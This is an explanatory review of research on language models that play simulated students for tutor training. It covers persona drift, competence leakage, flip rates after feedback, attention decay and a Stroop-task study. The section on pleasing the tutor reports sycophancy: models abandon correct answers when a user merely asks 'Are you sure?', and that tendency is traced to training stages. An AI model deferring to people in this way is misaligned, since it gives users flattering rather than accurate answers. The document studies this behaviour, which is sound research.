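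The researchers also changed the persona in the scripted condition, adding a passage that told the student to answer "in a way that is consistent with your ADHD symptoms". Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attribute the 97% reduction to conversation structure alone, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of this instruction.

### What scripting costs

A tight script can make a conversation less natural, for example when a friend asks "What do you mean by that?" three times in nine messages, regardless of the answer. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that a tight script can mechanically draw out the traits they are measuring.

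The results for the default students suggest that a script can create a trait. Their persona gave them no symptoms, and in free conversation the observers' scores stayed just under 3. With the fixed questions, the scores started at 6.0 and rose to 8.5. Asking whether group work is challenging invites an answer about difficulties, which a model playing any student can supply. The added sentence about ADHD symptoms may also have contributed, if the default students received it. Part of what the observers saw in scripted conversations may therefore have come from the script rather than the persona.

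Fixed questions pose a more basic problem for tutor training, because choosing what to ask is a large part of what trainees come to practise. They suit a developer who wants to compare two versions of a simulated student under equal conditions. For a practice session, a designer could instead build repeated occasions for the student's traits to show into the lesson. A long explanation, a task with several steps and a piece of group work would each give a distractible student a chance to lose focus, while leaving the tutor free to respond. The study did not include such lessons. Its conversations were chats with a friend, so the student mostly described difficulties in class and didn't have to show them while working on a problem.

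### How far to trust the judges

The evidence for a decline comes from language models' ratings, which were checked against human ratings on only 20 texts, all from the first experiment. Five psychologists with master's degrees rated these texts, each an account of a workday, without knowing the personas. Their average scores agreed very closely with the models', at 0.95 on a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few texts (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.99).

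An earlier version of the study, *Stable Personas* (2026), describes the sample as six high-intensity accounts, six moderate, six low and two default. This wide range makes agreement easier, because almost anyone can tell a very distracted narrator from a very organised one. The psychologists did not rate any segments of dialogue, so their check supports the models' judgements of full accounts, most of them written under instructions to show ADHD, but does not test how well the models judge three replies from a casual chat.

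The judge models agreed less with one another in free conversation (0.72) than in scripted conversation (0.87). Within the free conversations, agreement fell from 0.80 for the first three replies to 0.68 and then 0.63 for later ones. Some of this fall is arithmetic, because the coefficient drops when the students become more alike. The fall is also consistent with later replies giving the judges less evidence.

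The judges also differed in severity. Claude gave high-intensity students an average of 18.4 in free conversation, while GPT-5.1 gave the same students 9.2. That gap is more than twice the size of the drift. It doesn't explain the drift, since a lenient judge would normally be lenient at both the start and the end, but it makes a single score weak evidence of how a person would see the student. *Stable Personas* also cautions that models may agree because they share the same biases.

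### Asking the same questions after a hundred rounds

Asking the same questions at different points in a conversation can help show whether a character is fading or has just had few occasions to appear. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) did this in *Persistent Personas?* with fictional characters instead of students. Seven models played eight characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, the computer HAL 9000 and the conceited hunter Gaston. Each dialogue ran for just over 100 rounds, with one character reply per round, which is longer than nearly any real conversation with a chatbot.

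The procedure had three steps:

1. The researchers generated the long dialogues. In some, an interviewer asked about the character's childhood, fears and favourite books. In others, a user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.
2. They cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from an empty conversation to the complete one.
3. After each cut, they put the same set of test questions to the model. Some concerned the character's life and expertise, and others came from a personality interview.

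Although the questions were the same at every length, answers to questions about the character got worse as the preceding dialogue grew longer, and the personality shown in the interview moved further from the character's. This is the best evidence here that a long conversation can weaken a persona even when the opportunities to show it stay the same. But it concerns famous characters and dialogues about ten times as long as those of Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, so it doesn't establish that their simulated students' personas had weakened by the ninth reply.

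The researchers also rated the replies within the long dialogues for knowledge, style and how well they stayed in character. All three ratings fell, more so when the user wanted help with tasks than when an interviewer asked about the character. Tutoring is more like the task dialogues, because the tutor keeps setting problems. The match is imperfect because a tutor may expect a muddled attempt from a student, while a user who asks for a recipe expects a good one.

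As the characters faded, their answers became more like those of the same model with no persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured this by searching for word combinations that distinguished the two, such as "Gaston" together with "fights" for the character and "As an AI" for the plain model. They found 41% fewer of these patterns after the full dialogues than at the start. After 102 rounds of interview, for example, the model playing Lestat answered a question about crack cocaine with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant."

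A simulated student who drifts in this direction would become more articulate, more helpful and better at the subject. The ADHD study can't show whether its students were drifting this way, because the default student scores so low on the ADHD scale that any loss of symptoms counts as a move towards it, whatever else has changed.

Even the longest dialogues fitted within each model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, so lack of space does not explain the loss of the persona. Larger models lost less of the character than smaller ones, but the loss was still significant in the largest. A language model did most of the scoring here too. One of the researchers checked 250 of its judgements and agreed with it substantially overall, but only moderately on which of two answers better suited the character.

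### An older result about self-reports and size

Contrary to later work, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) found that models' self-reports shifted during conversations, and that larger models shifted more. Pairs of models discussed 36 personal themes, borrowed from a psychology experiment on how strangers become close. Each model answered every theme once, and filled in 14 questionnaires after the 12th, 24th and 36th themes. The smallest Llama 3.1 model showed no significant change on 23 of 40 scales, compared with seven for the largest.

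Most of this comes from conversations in which the models had no persona. Small models often answered as an AI or explained the concept in the question. Large ones made up a past for themselves, which Choi and colleagues think influenced their later answers. Because these models had no assigned character to maintain, the finding about size doesn't contradict the later one that larger models maintain an assigned persona better.

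When Choi and colleagues did assign personas, the results depended on the model. GPT-4o was steady on five of the 40 scales without a persona, and on two or six with one, depending on the type of persona. The largest Llama model improved from seven steady scales to 10 or 16, again depending on the type. These counts reflect whether a change was statistically significant, not how large it was, so they are hard to compare with a 36-point score. In the ADHD study, one rise in self-reports of just 0.14 points per three replies was statistically significant. The models have also changed a good deal since 2024.

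### Taking the description away

In *EduPersona*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated classroom students based on five personality dimensions, each either high or low. They fine-tuned three open models on classroom dialogues rewritten in the style of each personality. In one test, the fine-tuned models and GPT-4o each played students in a ten-turn English lesson, and a language model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how well it fitted the personality.

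The fine-tuned version of Qwen3 averaged 0.92. GPT-4o averaged 0.48 and scored below 0.50 in the later turns, all within ten student replies. The test removed the persona instructions partway through, so GPT-4o then had to infer its character from the conversation so far, whereas the fine-tuned models had learned the personality in training. The result shows that GPT-4o stays in character poorly when it has only a transcript to work from. It doesn't show how quickly a simulated student drifts when the persona stays in the system prompt, as it did in the study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues.

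The scores also don't measure part of what a tutor would mean by consistency, because the judge is instructed to assess only the student's latest reply and not to use earlier turns as a reference. A student could say that she loves poetry, deny it two replies later, and score well both times, as long as each reply suited her personality.

In a separate test on single replies, some personalities were harder to play than others, even after fine-tuning. Highly conscientious students scored 0.73 and highly open ones 0.78, while anxious students scored 0.90 and careless ones 0.89. Zhu and colleagues suggest that idealised students sound like machines because models tend to give complete, correct answers. The scoring may add to the difference, because the judge has to mark down replies that seem formulaic. A conscientious student's complete, well-ordered answer could lose points even though it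 fits the persona.

### Catching contradictions

A simulated student can keep its assigned personality and still contradict facts about its background. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *PICON*, using a method based on police interrogation. An AI questioner asked ten questions about basic facts such as age, work and family, then 40 more that each built on earlier answers, and then repeated the first ten. The researchers used this procedure on eight groups of ten simulated people and on 63 real people.

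Linked questions can expose contradictions that comparing two replies would miss. One simulated person gave a spouse's full name, then said that someone of that name had died in 2004, and later gave 2018 as the year of the marriage. These statements contradict each other only when all three are taken together.

The main score combines two rates, each from 0 to 1:

$$IC = \frac{2 \times S_{\text{coop}} \times S_{\text{nc}}}{S_{\text{coop}} + S_{\text{nc}}}$$

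*IC* stands for internal consistency. $S_{\text{coop}}$ is the share of replies that answer the question, and $S_{\text{nc}}$ is the share that don't contradict anything said earlier. The formula gives a low score if either share is low, so a simulated person can't score well by refusing to answer.

Real people averaged 0.90 and the best simulated group 0.81. The best group avoided contradictions in 97% of its replies, compared with 94% for the real people, and four other simulated groups also beat the human figure. These groups lost points instead by evading questions or giving irrelevant answers. The best group gave proper answers 71% of the time, compared with 86% for the real people.

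Results on the repeated questions were more mixed. Several groups matched their earlier answers as often, or nearly as often, as real people did. Three did much worse, and one simulated person's birth year changed from 1999 to 1944. To test whether the long conversation was responsible, Kim and colleagues also repeated the basic questions in a new session. OpenCharacter, a model trained for role-play, gave matching answers 59% of the time across sessions but only 14% within one long session, so the questions in between seem to have made its answers much less consistent. For the commercial service Character.ai, the figures were 55% and 46%, which suggests that its characters were unstable from the start. Across the eight groups, internal consistency and agreement on the repeated questions mostly declined only slightly as the sessions grew longer.

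The rule about evasion needs changing for simulated students. Real pupils often say "I don't know", and if Mia, the shy eleven-year-old, says it when a tutor asks why her method works, she is probably in character. The same answer to a question about her age would be a fault. A version of this test for students would have to compare each "I don't know" with what the student is supposed to know according to the persona.

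## Why does a struggling student suddenly know the answer?

The model that plays Mia can add fractions correctly. To stay in character, it must not show that ability in any reply, although its developers trained it to be correct and helpful and to fix its own mistakes. Yuan and colleagues call this the competence paradox. They think a language model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert habits keep shaping its reasoning even while it writes a beginner's answer.

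Knowing the answer doesn't make it impossible to play a struggling student, however. Yuan and colleagues themselves mention experts who feign ignorance to get a learner to explain something. But an expert who plays a beginner has some idea of what that beginner would and wouldn't understand. A persona such as "a weak student in mathematics" doesn't specify this, so the model has to decide it again for each reply.

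The declaration of a learner's knowledge that Yuan and colleagues ask for would settle it beforehand. They call it an epistemic state specification and distinguish five levels, illustrated here with Mia:

| Level | What the designer has specified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing about the learner's knowledge | "You are a student" |
| E1 | Fixed limits | Mia can't add fractions with different bottom numbers, and this never changes |
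| E2 | Limits that move with the curriculum | She can do it once the class has finished unit four |
| E3 | A misconception that produces her errors | She adds the top numbers and then the bottom numbers |
| E4 | Knowledge and changes fitted to data | Her errors and her progress match records of real pupils |

They place GPTeach, the simulation for programming assistants, at E1. A beginner whose knowledge stays fixed may be enough if the trainee only has to find out what a pupil is thinking. If the trainee also has to teach the pupil a better way of thinking, the exercise needs a rule for when the pupil learns it.

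A specification lets an observer identify a lapse but doesn't prevent one. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal assumes developers can enforce the limits they write down. Yuan and colleagues ran no experiments, so evidence on whether models respect such limits must come from other work.

### Three ways to tell a student she is wrong

Do and colleagues tested whether simulated students change their answers for the right reason. Suppose Mia has said that ½ + ⅓ is ⅖. Her tutor could respond with any of three kinds of feedback:

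- **Targeted** feedback addresses her misconception: "Halves and thirds are different sizes, so you can't just add the bottom numbers."
- **Misaligned** feedback addresses a mistake she didn't make: "You only turn the second fraction upside down when you're dividing."
- **Generic** feedback gives no help. In the study it was always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

If Mia's answer comes from a misconception, targeted feedback should often lead her to ⅚. After the other two kinds of feedback, she should mostly keep her answer, question the tutor or become confused.

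The researchers took about 1,000 problems from each of two collections. One, Malrule, pairs arithmetic problems with the faulty rules that produce particular wrong answers. The other, from Eedi, a mathematics platform used in British schools, contains multiple-choice questions whose wrong options are labelled with misconceptions. A language model wrote the targeted and misaligned feedback and was told not to reveal the answer. Seven models, with between 4 billion and 120 billion parameters, then played the student.

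Do and colleagues call a change to the correct answer a flip, and combine the flip rates into a Selective Flip Score:

$$SFS = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

$F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of students who flip after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. The score is 1 if every student flips after targeted feedback and none flips after the other two kinds, and 0 if targeted feedback works no better than the average of the other two.

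These are the results for four of the models on Malrule:

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, the average of the two control rates is ½(0.89 + 0.73) = 0.81, and 0.91 − 0.81 = 0.10. Even this low score flatters the model, as a rearrangement of the formula shows:

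$$SFS = (F_T - F_M) + \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M - F_G) = 0.02 + 0.08$$

Only 0.02 comes from feedback that addresses the right misconception. The other 0.08 comes from the model flipping more often after a detailed hint than after a bare "wrong", even when the hint is irrelevant. When Do and colleagues examined the same two differences across all seven models, sensitivity to the right misconception was close to zero in each, and mainly the weaker models responded to detail regardless of its relevance. On the Eedi questions, scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.11.

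Do and colleagues report that models better at solving the problems were less selective. They measured ability by the flip rate after generic feedback, which the SFS formula subtracts, so some of that relationship comes from the formula itself. A model that flips 95% of the time after any feedback also has little room to be selective. The finding still makes sense, since a model has to be able to solve a problem before it can suddenly give the right answer.

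### The replies look like learning

Flip rates measure only whether the student reached the correct answer. To see how students responded, Do and colleagues sorted the replies into six categories. Their examples use a student who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and so gets 63 instead of 57 for 82 − 25.

| Category | What the student does after the feedback |
|---|---|
| Correct flip | Realises that she forgot to borrow, works through the columns again and gets 57 |
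| Sycophantic flip | Says the teacher is right and answers 57, with no explanation |
| Different wrong answer | Tries to borrow and gets 53 |
| Constructive pushback | Defends 63 and asks why she can't take the smaller digit from the larger |
| Passive maintenance | Thanks the teacher, doesn't know what to change and keeps 63 |
| Confusion | Doesn't settle on an answer |

The name "correct flip" can mislead, because the reply is appropriate only if the feedback was about borrowing. Correct flips dominated after all three kinds of feedback, while sycophantic flips, in which the student just gives in, were rare. A tutor would therefore usually see a student who seems to have understood an explanation, even when the explanation was about something else.

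In one case, the student had to solve |x + 1| = −14 and had answered 13. The equation has no solution, because an absolute value is never negative. The targeted feedback included this explanation, while the misaligned feedback covered only the fact that the bars apply to the whole expression x + 1. After the misaligned feedback, the student exclaimed that she had forgotten that an absolute value can never be negative, and concluded that there was no solution. Her tutor had mentioned neither point, so the model had supplied both the answer and the reason.

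*BEAGLE* (2026), which presents a simulator of novice learners, reports a similar tendency. Ordinary language models repeated the same type of error in only 7.8% of runs, compared with 86.2% for the paper's constrained simulator and 92.0% for an older rule-based program. The paper considers 7.8% far too low because real novices often lack the skill to see what they keep doing wrong.

### Did the student have a misconception to lose?

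In their experiment, Do and colleagues told the models that they were students learning mathematics, believed their answer was correct, and should respond as a real student would. The prompt then gave the problem, the wrong answer and the teacher's feedback, but no description of the misconception.

This weakens the conclusion. A wrong answer can come from a misconception or a slip, and a pupil who has slipped may well find the mistake when a teacher asks her to try again. A model that corrects itself in this way hasn't contradicted the prompt. The experiment shows that a wrong answer and an instruction to believe it aren't enough to produce a lasting misconception, but not what the same models would do with a full description of one.

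Two further tests partly answer the objection. In the first, the prompt also included an instruction for the student to consider whether the feedback related to how she had approached the problem. For Llama 3.3 70B on Malrule, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.14, entirely because the student flipped less often after generic feedback (0.66 instead of 0.73). The rates for targeted and misaligned feedback stayed at 0.91 and 0.89, so the student was no better at telling a relevant hint from an irrelevant one. The five models outside the Llama family still scored 0.02 or less.

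The second test addresses the missing description more directly. The model explained its wrong answer in one sentence before receiving feedback, and the explanation stayed in the context. Several models, particularly the stronger ones, worked out the faulty rule from the wrong answer and gave coherent explanations that matched the intended misconception, but they still dropped the rule as readily as before. The smallest Qwen model explained its answer poorly, and afterwards gave more muddled replies and new wrong answers.

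So the models could describe a misconception without keeping to it. But a sentence explaining one past answer is weaker than a standing instruction to keep reasoning that way, and two student replies are not a long conversation. Other designers state the student's gaps explicitly. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026), for example, converts a list of ones and zeros, one for each skill, into a profile that names the skills a student has and those she lacks. Repeating the three kinds of feedback with such a profile would be a fairer test of prompting. Do and colleagues instead trained two of the models to be more selective, with better results.

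Their standard also requires a comparison with real pupils, which the study doesn't include. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), a trial on the Eedi platform, provides part of that comparison. Pupils aged 13 to 15 who got a question wrong received either a written hint about their mistake or a live chat with a tutor, then tried the same question again. After the hint, 65.4% answered correctly, compared with 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor. Guessing among the remaining options would have given 33.3%.

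Six of the seven models flipped in at least 90% of Eedi cases after a single targeted message. They behaved more like pupils after a whole tutoring session than pupils who had read one hint. The comparison is rough because the questions and the wording of the feedback differed. It also doesn't include how often real pupils correct themselves after a hint about the wrong mistake, which is the figure that matters most for the Selective Flip Score.

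### Pleasing the tutor or solving the problem

Do and colleagues call the failure "sycophantic problem solving", a phrase that combines two explanations. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the person it is talking to. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models respond when users challenge their answers, earlier researchers traced it partly to human raters, who tend to prefer replies that agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared versions of the same models from different points in training. The later stages, which turn a raw language model into an assistant, made the models more likely to give up a correct answer when a user only asked "Are you sure?" This change had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies.

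Sycophancy can explain only why Mia abandons ⅖ when her tutor disapproves. The tutor says just "try again", which gives her no answer to agree with, so the model must have solved the problem itself to reach ⅚.

The experiment by Do and colleagues can't distinguish a model that defers to the tutor from one that rechecks its work. The tutor only challenges wrong answers, so both models would produce the same result. Challenging a correct answer would distinguish them, because deferring to the tutor would then mean giving up the right answer.

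Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, ran this kind of test in ordinary question answering, where the models had no student to play. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions, and a user then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee varied how much the model could write before it had to give a final answer. The limits were in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. These are the results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on a broad test of general knowledge:

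| Longest reply allowed | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% |

With more room to reason after a challenge, the model corrected more than three times as many wrong answers, while the share of right answers it abandoned rose much less. Much of its response to a challenge therefore appears to be fresh problem-solving, which a short reply cuts off. *Not One Belief*, by contrast, reports that empty challenges led to correct answers being abandoned and didn't lead to wrong ones being corrected. The results may differ partly because of the room allowed for reasoning.

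Mia's case should be easier for the model than either of these. The models in Lee's study gave wrong answers because they had failed to find the right ones. The model playing Mia starts from an assigned error and may find the correct solution at once. This would fit the flip rates after generic feedback in Do and colleagues' study, which were above 0.9 for five of the seven models.

If the account is right, telling a simulated student not to give in to pressure deals with only half the problem. Lee tried an instruction not to change an answer without a reason, and it had no measurable effect on the Qwen model with short replies.

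The model's superior knowledge can't explain why a bored pupil suddenly becomes keen, because there is no problem to solve. A general tendency to cooperate with the tutor seems a better explanation. Pan and colleagues didn't test this in TutorUp, but their prompt left the timing and size of such changes to the model, and a model with no rule to follow may default to being agreeable.

### Pupils with a detailed profile

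Unlike Do and colleagues' students, the pupils that Xu and colleagues studied had explicit profiles. Two of the three researchers work at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American test developer, and the transcripts come from ETS's simulations for teachers.

One pupil, Raphael, is a third grader who gets 351 for 325 − 74 because he takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column. His profile says that he doesn't understand borrowing and won't learn it during the conversation. If the teacher gives him directions, he follows them, but he goes back to his own method on the next problem. The profile also lists what he can do, such as subtracting in his head when the starting number is 20 or less.

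The 130 transcripts contain 3,339 pupil replies. Human annotators had marked 488 departures from the profiles, about one for every seven replies. The subtraction conversations were long, with an average of 38 pupil replies each. Xu and colleagues divide competence leakage into two kinds:

- In **knowledge leakage**, the pupil uses facts or methods that the profile rules out. A teacher asks Raphael how many apples remain if she takes 30 from 325, and he says 295. His own method gives 315.
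- In **metacognitive leakage**, the pupil shows an awareness of his own thinking that he shouldn't have. Offered a hint, Raphael replies that he thinks he went wrong by taking the smaller digit from the larger each time.

The second reply does more damage to the exercise because the teacher is supposed to discover how Raphael thinks, and he has just given the diagnosis himself. Metacognitive leakage was the rarer kind, making up 12.4% of departures in the subtraction lesson, 10.7% in the science lesson and 7.7% in the addition lesson. Its rarity doesn't show that it is easier to prevent, because the researchers didn't control how often teachers asked questions that might provoke it.

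Pupils also erred by showing too little competence. When a teacher asked Raphael to take 70 from 120, he said he didn't know, although his method yields 150. Xu and colleagues describe too much competence as the predominant problem in all three lessons, but in the addition lesson its two kinds made up only 44.2% of departures.

The study includes only transcripts with a departure, so its figure of one reply in seven doesn't show how often departures usually occur. A separate study by ETS gives a better idea. Twenty-eight educators each taught Neil, a simulated third-grader who thinks that a larger bottom number makes a larger fraction, and 93.3% of his replies fitted his profile. Even so, if each reply had a 6.7% chance of departing from the profile, independently of the others, about three-quarters of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one departure.

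### Asking the same question with and without the conversation

When Xu and colleagues retested moments at which a pupil had known too much, they put the teacher's question to the model in four ways, three times each, always with the pupil's profile. GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile again at these rates:

| What the model received before the question | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier conversation (the question reworded where necessary) | 61.7% | 21.6% |
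| The original conversation, pasted into the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The original conversation, replayed as separate messages | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new version of the conversation, with the pupil's replies written afresh | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Raphael's profile stated his method exactly, yet GPT-5.3-chat departed from it in more than half of the isolated subtraction questions. The questions were chosen because the same model had already failed on them, but the result still shows that a clear description of a misconception isn't enough to make the model keep to it. The experiment by Do and colleagues couldn't establish this.

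The conversation made the problem worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that maintaining the misconception competes with responding to what the teacher wants. The model may also have been following earlier lapses in the transcript, since it is more natural for Raphael to borrow again once he has already done so. The lower rates with freshly written replies fit that idea, but the researchers didn't compare transcripts with and without earlier lapses.

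The selection of cases may also have raised the rates for GPT-5.3-chat, but it should matter less for other models, because the cases were not chosen for those models' mistakes. Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and two settings of GPT-5.5, and the isolated question produced the lowest rates in four of the five configurations. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

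The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 20 subtraction cases and 17 science cases, so a few unusual cases could shift them noticeably. Four language models judged whether each reply broke the profile. A person reviewed about 200 replies on which at least three of the models agreed, and accepted their verdict 81% of the time. Errors in judging could therefore explain a difference as small as the one between 61.7% and 70.0%.

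The results also don't show that leakage grows as a conversation lengthens, because the experiment didn't test the same question at different points in a conversation, such as after five replies and after thirty. It only compared questions asked with and without a preceding conversation.

### Better models and more reasoning

More capable models generally broke the profiles less often, whereas in the study by Do and colleagues, the better problem-solvers were the worst at keeping a wrong answer. The prompts may explain the difference. Raphael's profile specifies what he must get wrong and how, and more capable models are usually better at following detailed instructions. The students in the other study were given only a wrong answer to defend, so a more capable model was better able to solve the problem and had no specific instructions to restrain it. If so, the competence paradox is worst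 when the designer gives the least detail about the student's mistakes, but confirming this would require a single experiment with both kinds of prompt.

The comparison between models is also biased against GPT-5.3-chat, because the cases came from that model's failures. The two settings of GPT-5.5 can be compared more fairly, because they differ only in reasoning effort, meaning how much the model works through a problem before it replies. With high effort, GPT-5.5 broke the profile slightly less often on isolated questions, but more often in all three versions that included a conversation.

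Extra reasoning might let a model check its reply against the pupil's profile, but it could equally let the model finish the calculation that the pupil is supposed to get wrong. Xu and colleagues didn't examine the reasoning itself, so they can't say which happened. Evidence from another kind of role-play suggests that more reasoning doesn't always help. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested seven models with reasoning switched on and off as they played characters ranging from virtuous to villainous. Reasoning didn't reliably improve the portrayals, and sometimes made them slightly worse.

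### When should a student change?

Suppose a teacher explains borrowing to Raphael, and he then gets 251 for 325 − 74. By Xu and colleagues' standard, this is acceptable only if he is following the teacher's directions for the moment. If he has understood borrowing, he has broken his profile, because the exercise is about finding out how he thinks. Neil's teachers, by contrast, are supposed to help him learn to compare fractions, so they could not complete their exercise if he never changed his mind.

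Do and colleagues would want Raphael to change his answer if the explanation dealt with his actual mistake. *StudentSim* uses a simpler measure, "guidance responsiveness", which records how often a simulated student moves to the corrected answer after a tutor's guidance. GPT-5.4, prompted to play chess players, scored 0.72 out of 1 on this measure but only 0.23 on reproducing the moves those players really made. The measure doesn't include misdirected guidance for comparison, so a student who corrected herself after every remark, relevant or not, could score very well on it and close to zero on the Selective Flip Score.

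For tutor training, Yuan and colleagues want simulated pupils to improve gradually and in response to feedback. They warn that if a pupil masters a difficult idea after one simple hint, a trainee may learn to rely on simple hints. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI tutors, points out that a tutor trained on simulated students can likewise adapt to a speed of learning that real pupils never show. In learning by teaching, the harm falls on the real pupil, who does the teaching. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a simulated novice knows too much, the people teaching it may stop explaining and checking, and simply accept its answers.

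Gradual change isn't always realistic, however. About two-thirds of the pupils in the Eedi trial corrected their answer after reading a single hint, so a sudden right answer isn't strange in itself. But it doesn't show how much the pupil has learned. Among pupils who had chatted with a human tutor, 91.2% got the same question right on the second attempt, but only 60.7% answered the first question of the next unit correctly. The next unit covered a new topic, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the old mistake came back.

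Raphael's profile already separates following a method from learning it, since he can follow the teacher's steps on one problem and return to his own method on the next. A designer who wanted him to learn could keep that rule until he meets a condition, such as explaining in his own words why he has to exchange one hundred for ten tens. The teacher could then give him another subtraction problem to see which method he uses.

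## Why do instructions lose their hold in a long conversation?

Suppose Mia keeps to her ten-word limit for twenty replies and then starts writing paragraphs. The instruction in her persona is still at the top of the context, word for word, but it no longer has the same effect.

Most of the evidence about why models stop following instructions in long conversations comes from conversations without a simulated student. Leins and colleagues mention three possible causes of drift in their simulated students, all taken from earlier research on other uses of language models: fading attention to the system prompt, interference from accumulated text, and sycophancy. Their own experiment compares remedies. Like Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, they measured what the student said without examining the model's internal workings.

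### A shrinking share of attention

To generate each new token, a language model gives every earlier token in the context a weight and draws more information from those with larger weights. This is called attention. The weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose some. A model has many components called attention heads, each of which assigns its own weights.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, write the system prompt's share of one head's attention as

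$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s_B|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

Here $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the model writes the token after position $t$, and $|s_B|$ is the number of tokens in the system prompt. The attention decay hypothesis is that this share falls as the conversation grows, and that the prompt's influence falls with it.

The table uses invented numbers to show why the share might fall. Mia's persona is 200 tokens long. The second column assumes that every token gets the same weight, and the third assumes that each persona token gets five times the weight of a dialogue token.

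| Length of the dialogue | Persona's share, equal weights | Persona's share, five times the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 80% | 95% |
| 800 tokens | 20% | 56% |
| 1,800 tokens | 10% | 36% |

The persona's share of the model's attention shrinks as the conversation grows, even when the model gives it heavy weight. This doesn't by itself show that Mia's behaviour will change, because a small share may be enough to keep her replies short.

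To measure the behaviour itself, Li and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, with each copy sending one message per round. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." For each round, the researchers went back and replaced the partner's message with a fixed test question, such as what the chatbot would do as a tourist in London. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, which for the French instruction meant detecting the language. The chatbot therefore had the same opportunity to follow its instruction in every round, unlike in the free conversations about ADHD.

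In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, followed its system prompt less and less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it had never seen. If the partner had been told to always be joyful, for example, the model could only have picked this up from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 followed its own prompt better, but its score still fell by 10%.

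Li and colleagues then tracked attention in a smaller Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. In the attention head they examined, the system prompt's share of attention dropped sharply between replies but stayed almost level while the model wrote each one. Simple dilution, as in the table, would make the share fall with every token, whoever wrote it. The researchers suggest this is because a model's own words resemble what is already in the context, while its partner's words add something new. Their supporting proof applies to a simplified model that omits several components of a real one.

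The evidence linking attention to behaviour is limited. The attention figures come from one head and 12 conversations, while the main drift results come from a model ten times as large. Li and colleagues say they observed the two declines together but did not show that one caused the other. Their closest approach to a causal test was to artificially raise the larger model's attention to its system prompt, which made it follow the prompt better. But extra attention might strengthen any weak instruction, regardless of what had weakened it.

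Attention decay also only partly fits the student studies. The transcript grew for the simulated students who answered nine fixed questions about school too, yet observers' ratings of their ADHD symptoms stayed flat. Perhaps the questions refreshed the persona, but then the text's content matters more than its length. Leins and colleagues found that reinserting the whole persona reduced drift by only 35–38%. One might expect a larger reduction if distance from the persona were the whole problem, although each new copy stayed in the context for only one reply.

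### When two answers compete

A second explanation concerns the automatic responses that an instruction has to override. Psychologists study this in people with the Stroop task, in which a person has to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. If "RED" appears in blue, the right answer is "blue", but reading the word is so automatic that people have to suppress it. Psychologists call the ability to do this part of executive control.

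Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave this task to language models in *Deficient executive control in transformer attention*, a 2026 paper in PNAS Nexus. The models saw an image of a word list and had to name the colour of each word. According to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*, GPT-4o named 91% of mismatched colours correctly with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to twenty words, then fell to 24% at forty. When a list mixed matching and mismatched words, accuracy on the mismatched ones dropped to nearly zero. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, gave similar results.

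The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, reports that accuracy stayed excellent on long lists when word and colour matched, and that the models could read the words almost perfectly. They also named the colours of strings of Xs almost perfectly, Patel told Dolan (2026) in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*. Accuracy at naming colours therefore collapsed only when the list was long and the words conflicted with their colours.

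Patel argues that an instruction is a soft constraint because attention can only weigh it against other input. A person, by contrast, can hold to a rule and block the competing response from the outset.

Mia's case is similar. Adding fractions correctly is the well-practised response, like reading the word, and adding them her way is the instructed one, like naming the ink colour. These models can evidently identify what a task requires and still fail to do it. Some could explain a student's misconception but then dropped it. In the Stroop study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was shown ten mismatched words without instructions. It recognised the Stroop task and listed the word-colour pairs, but got only seven right.

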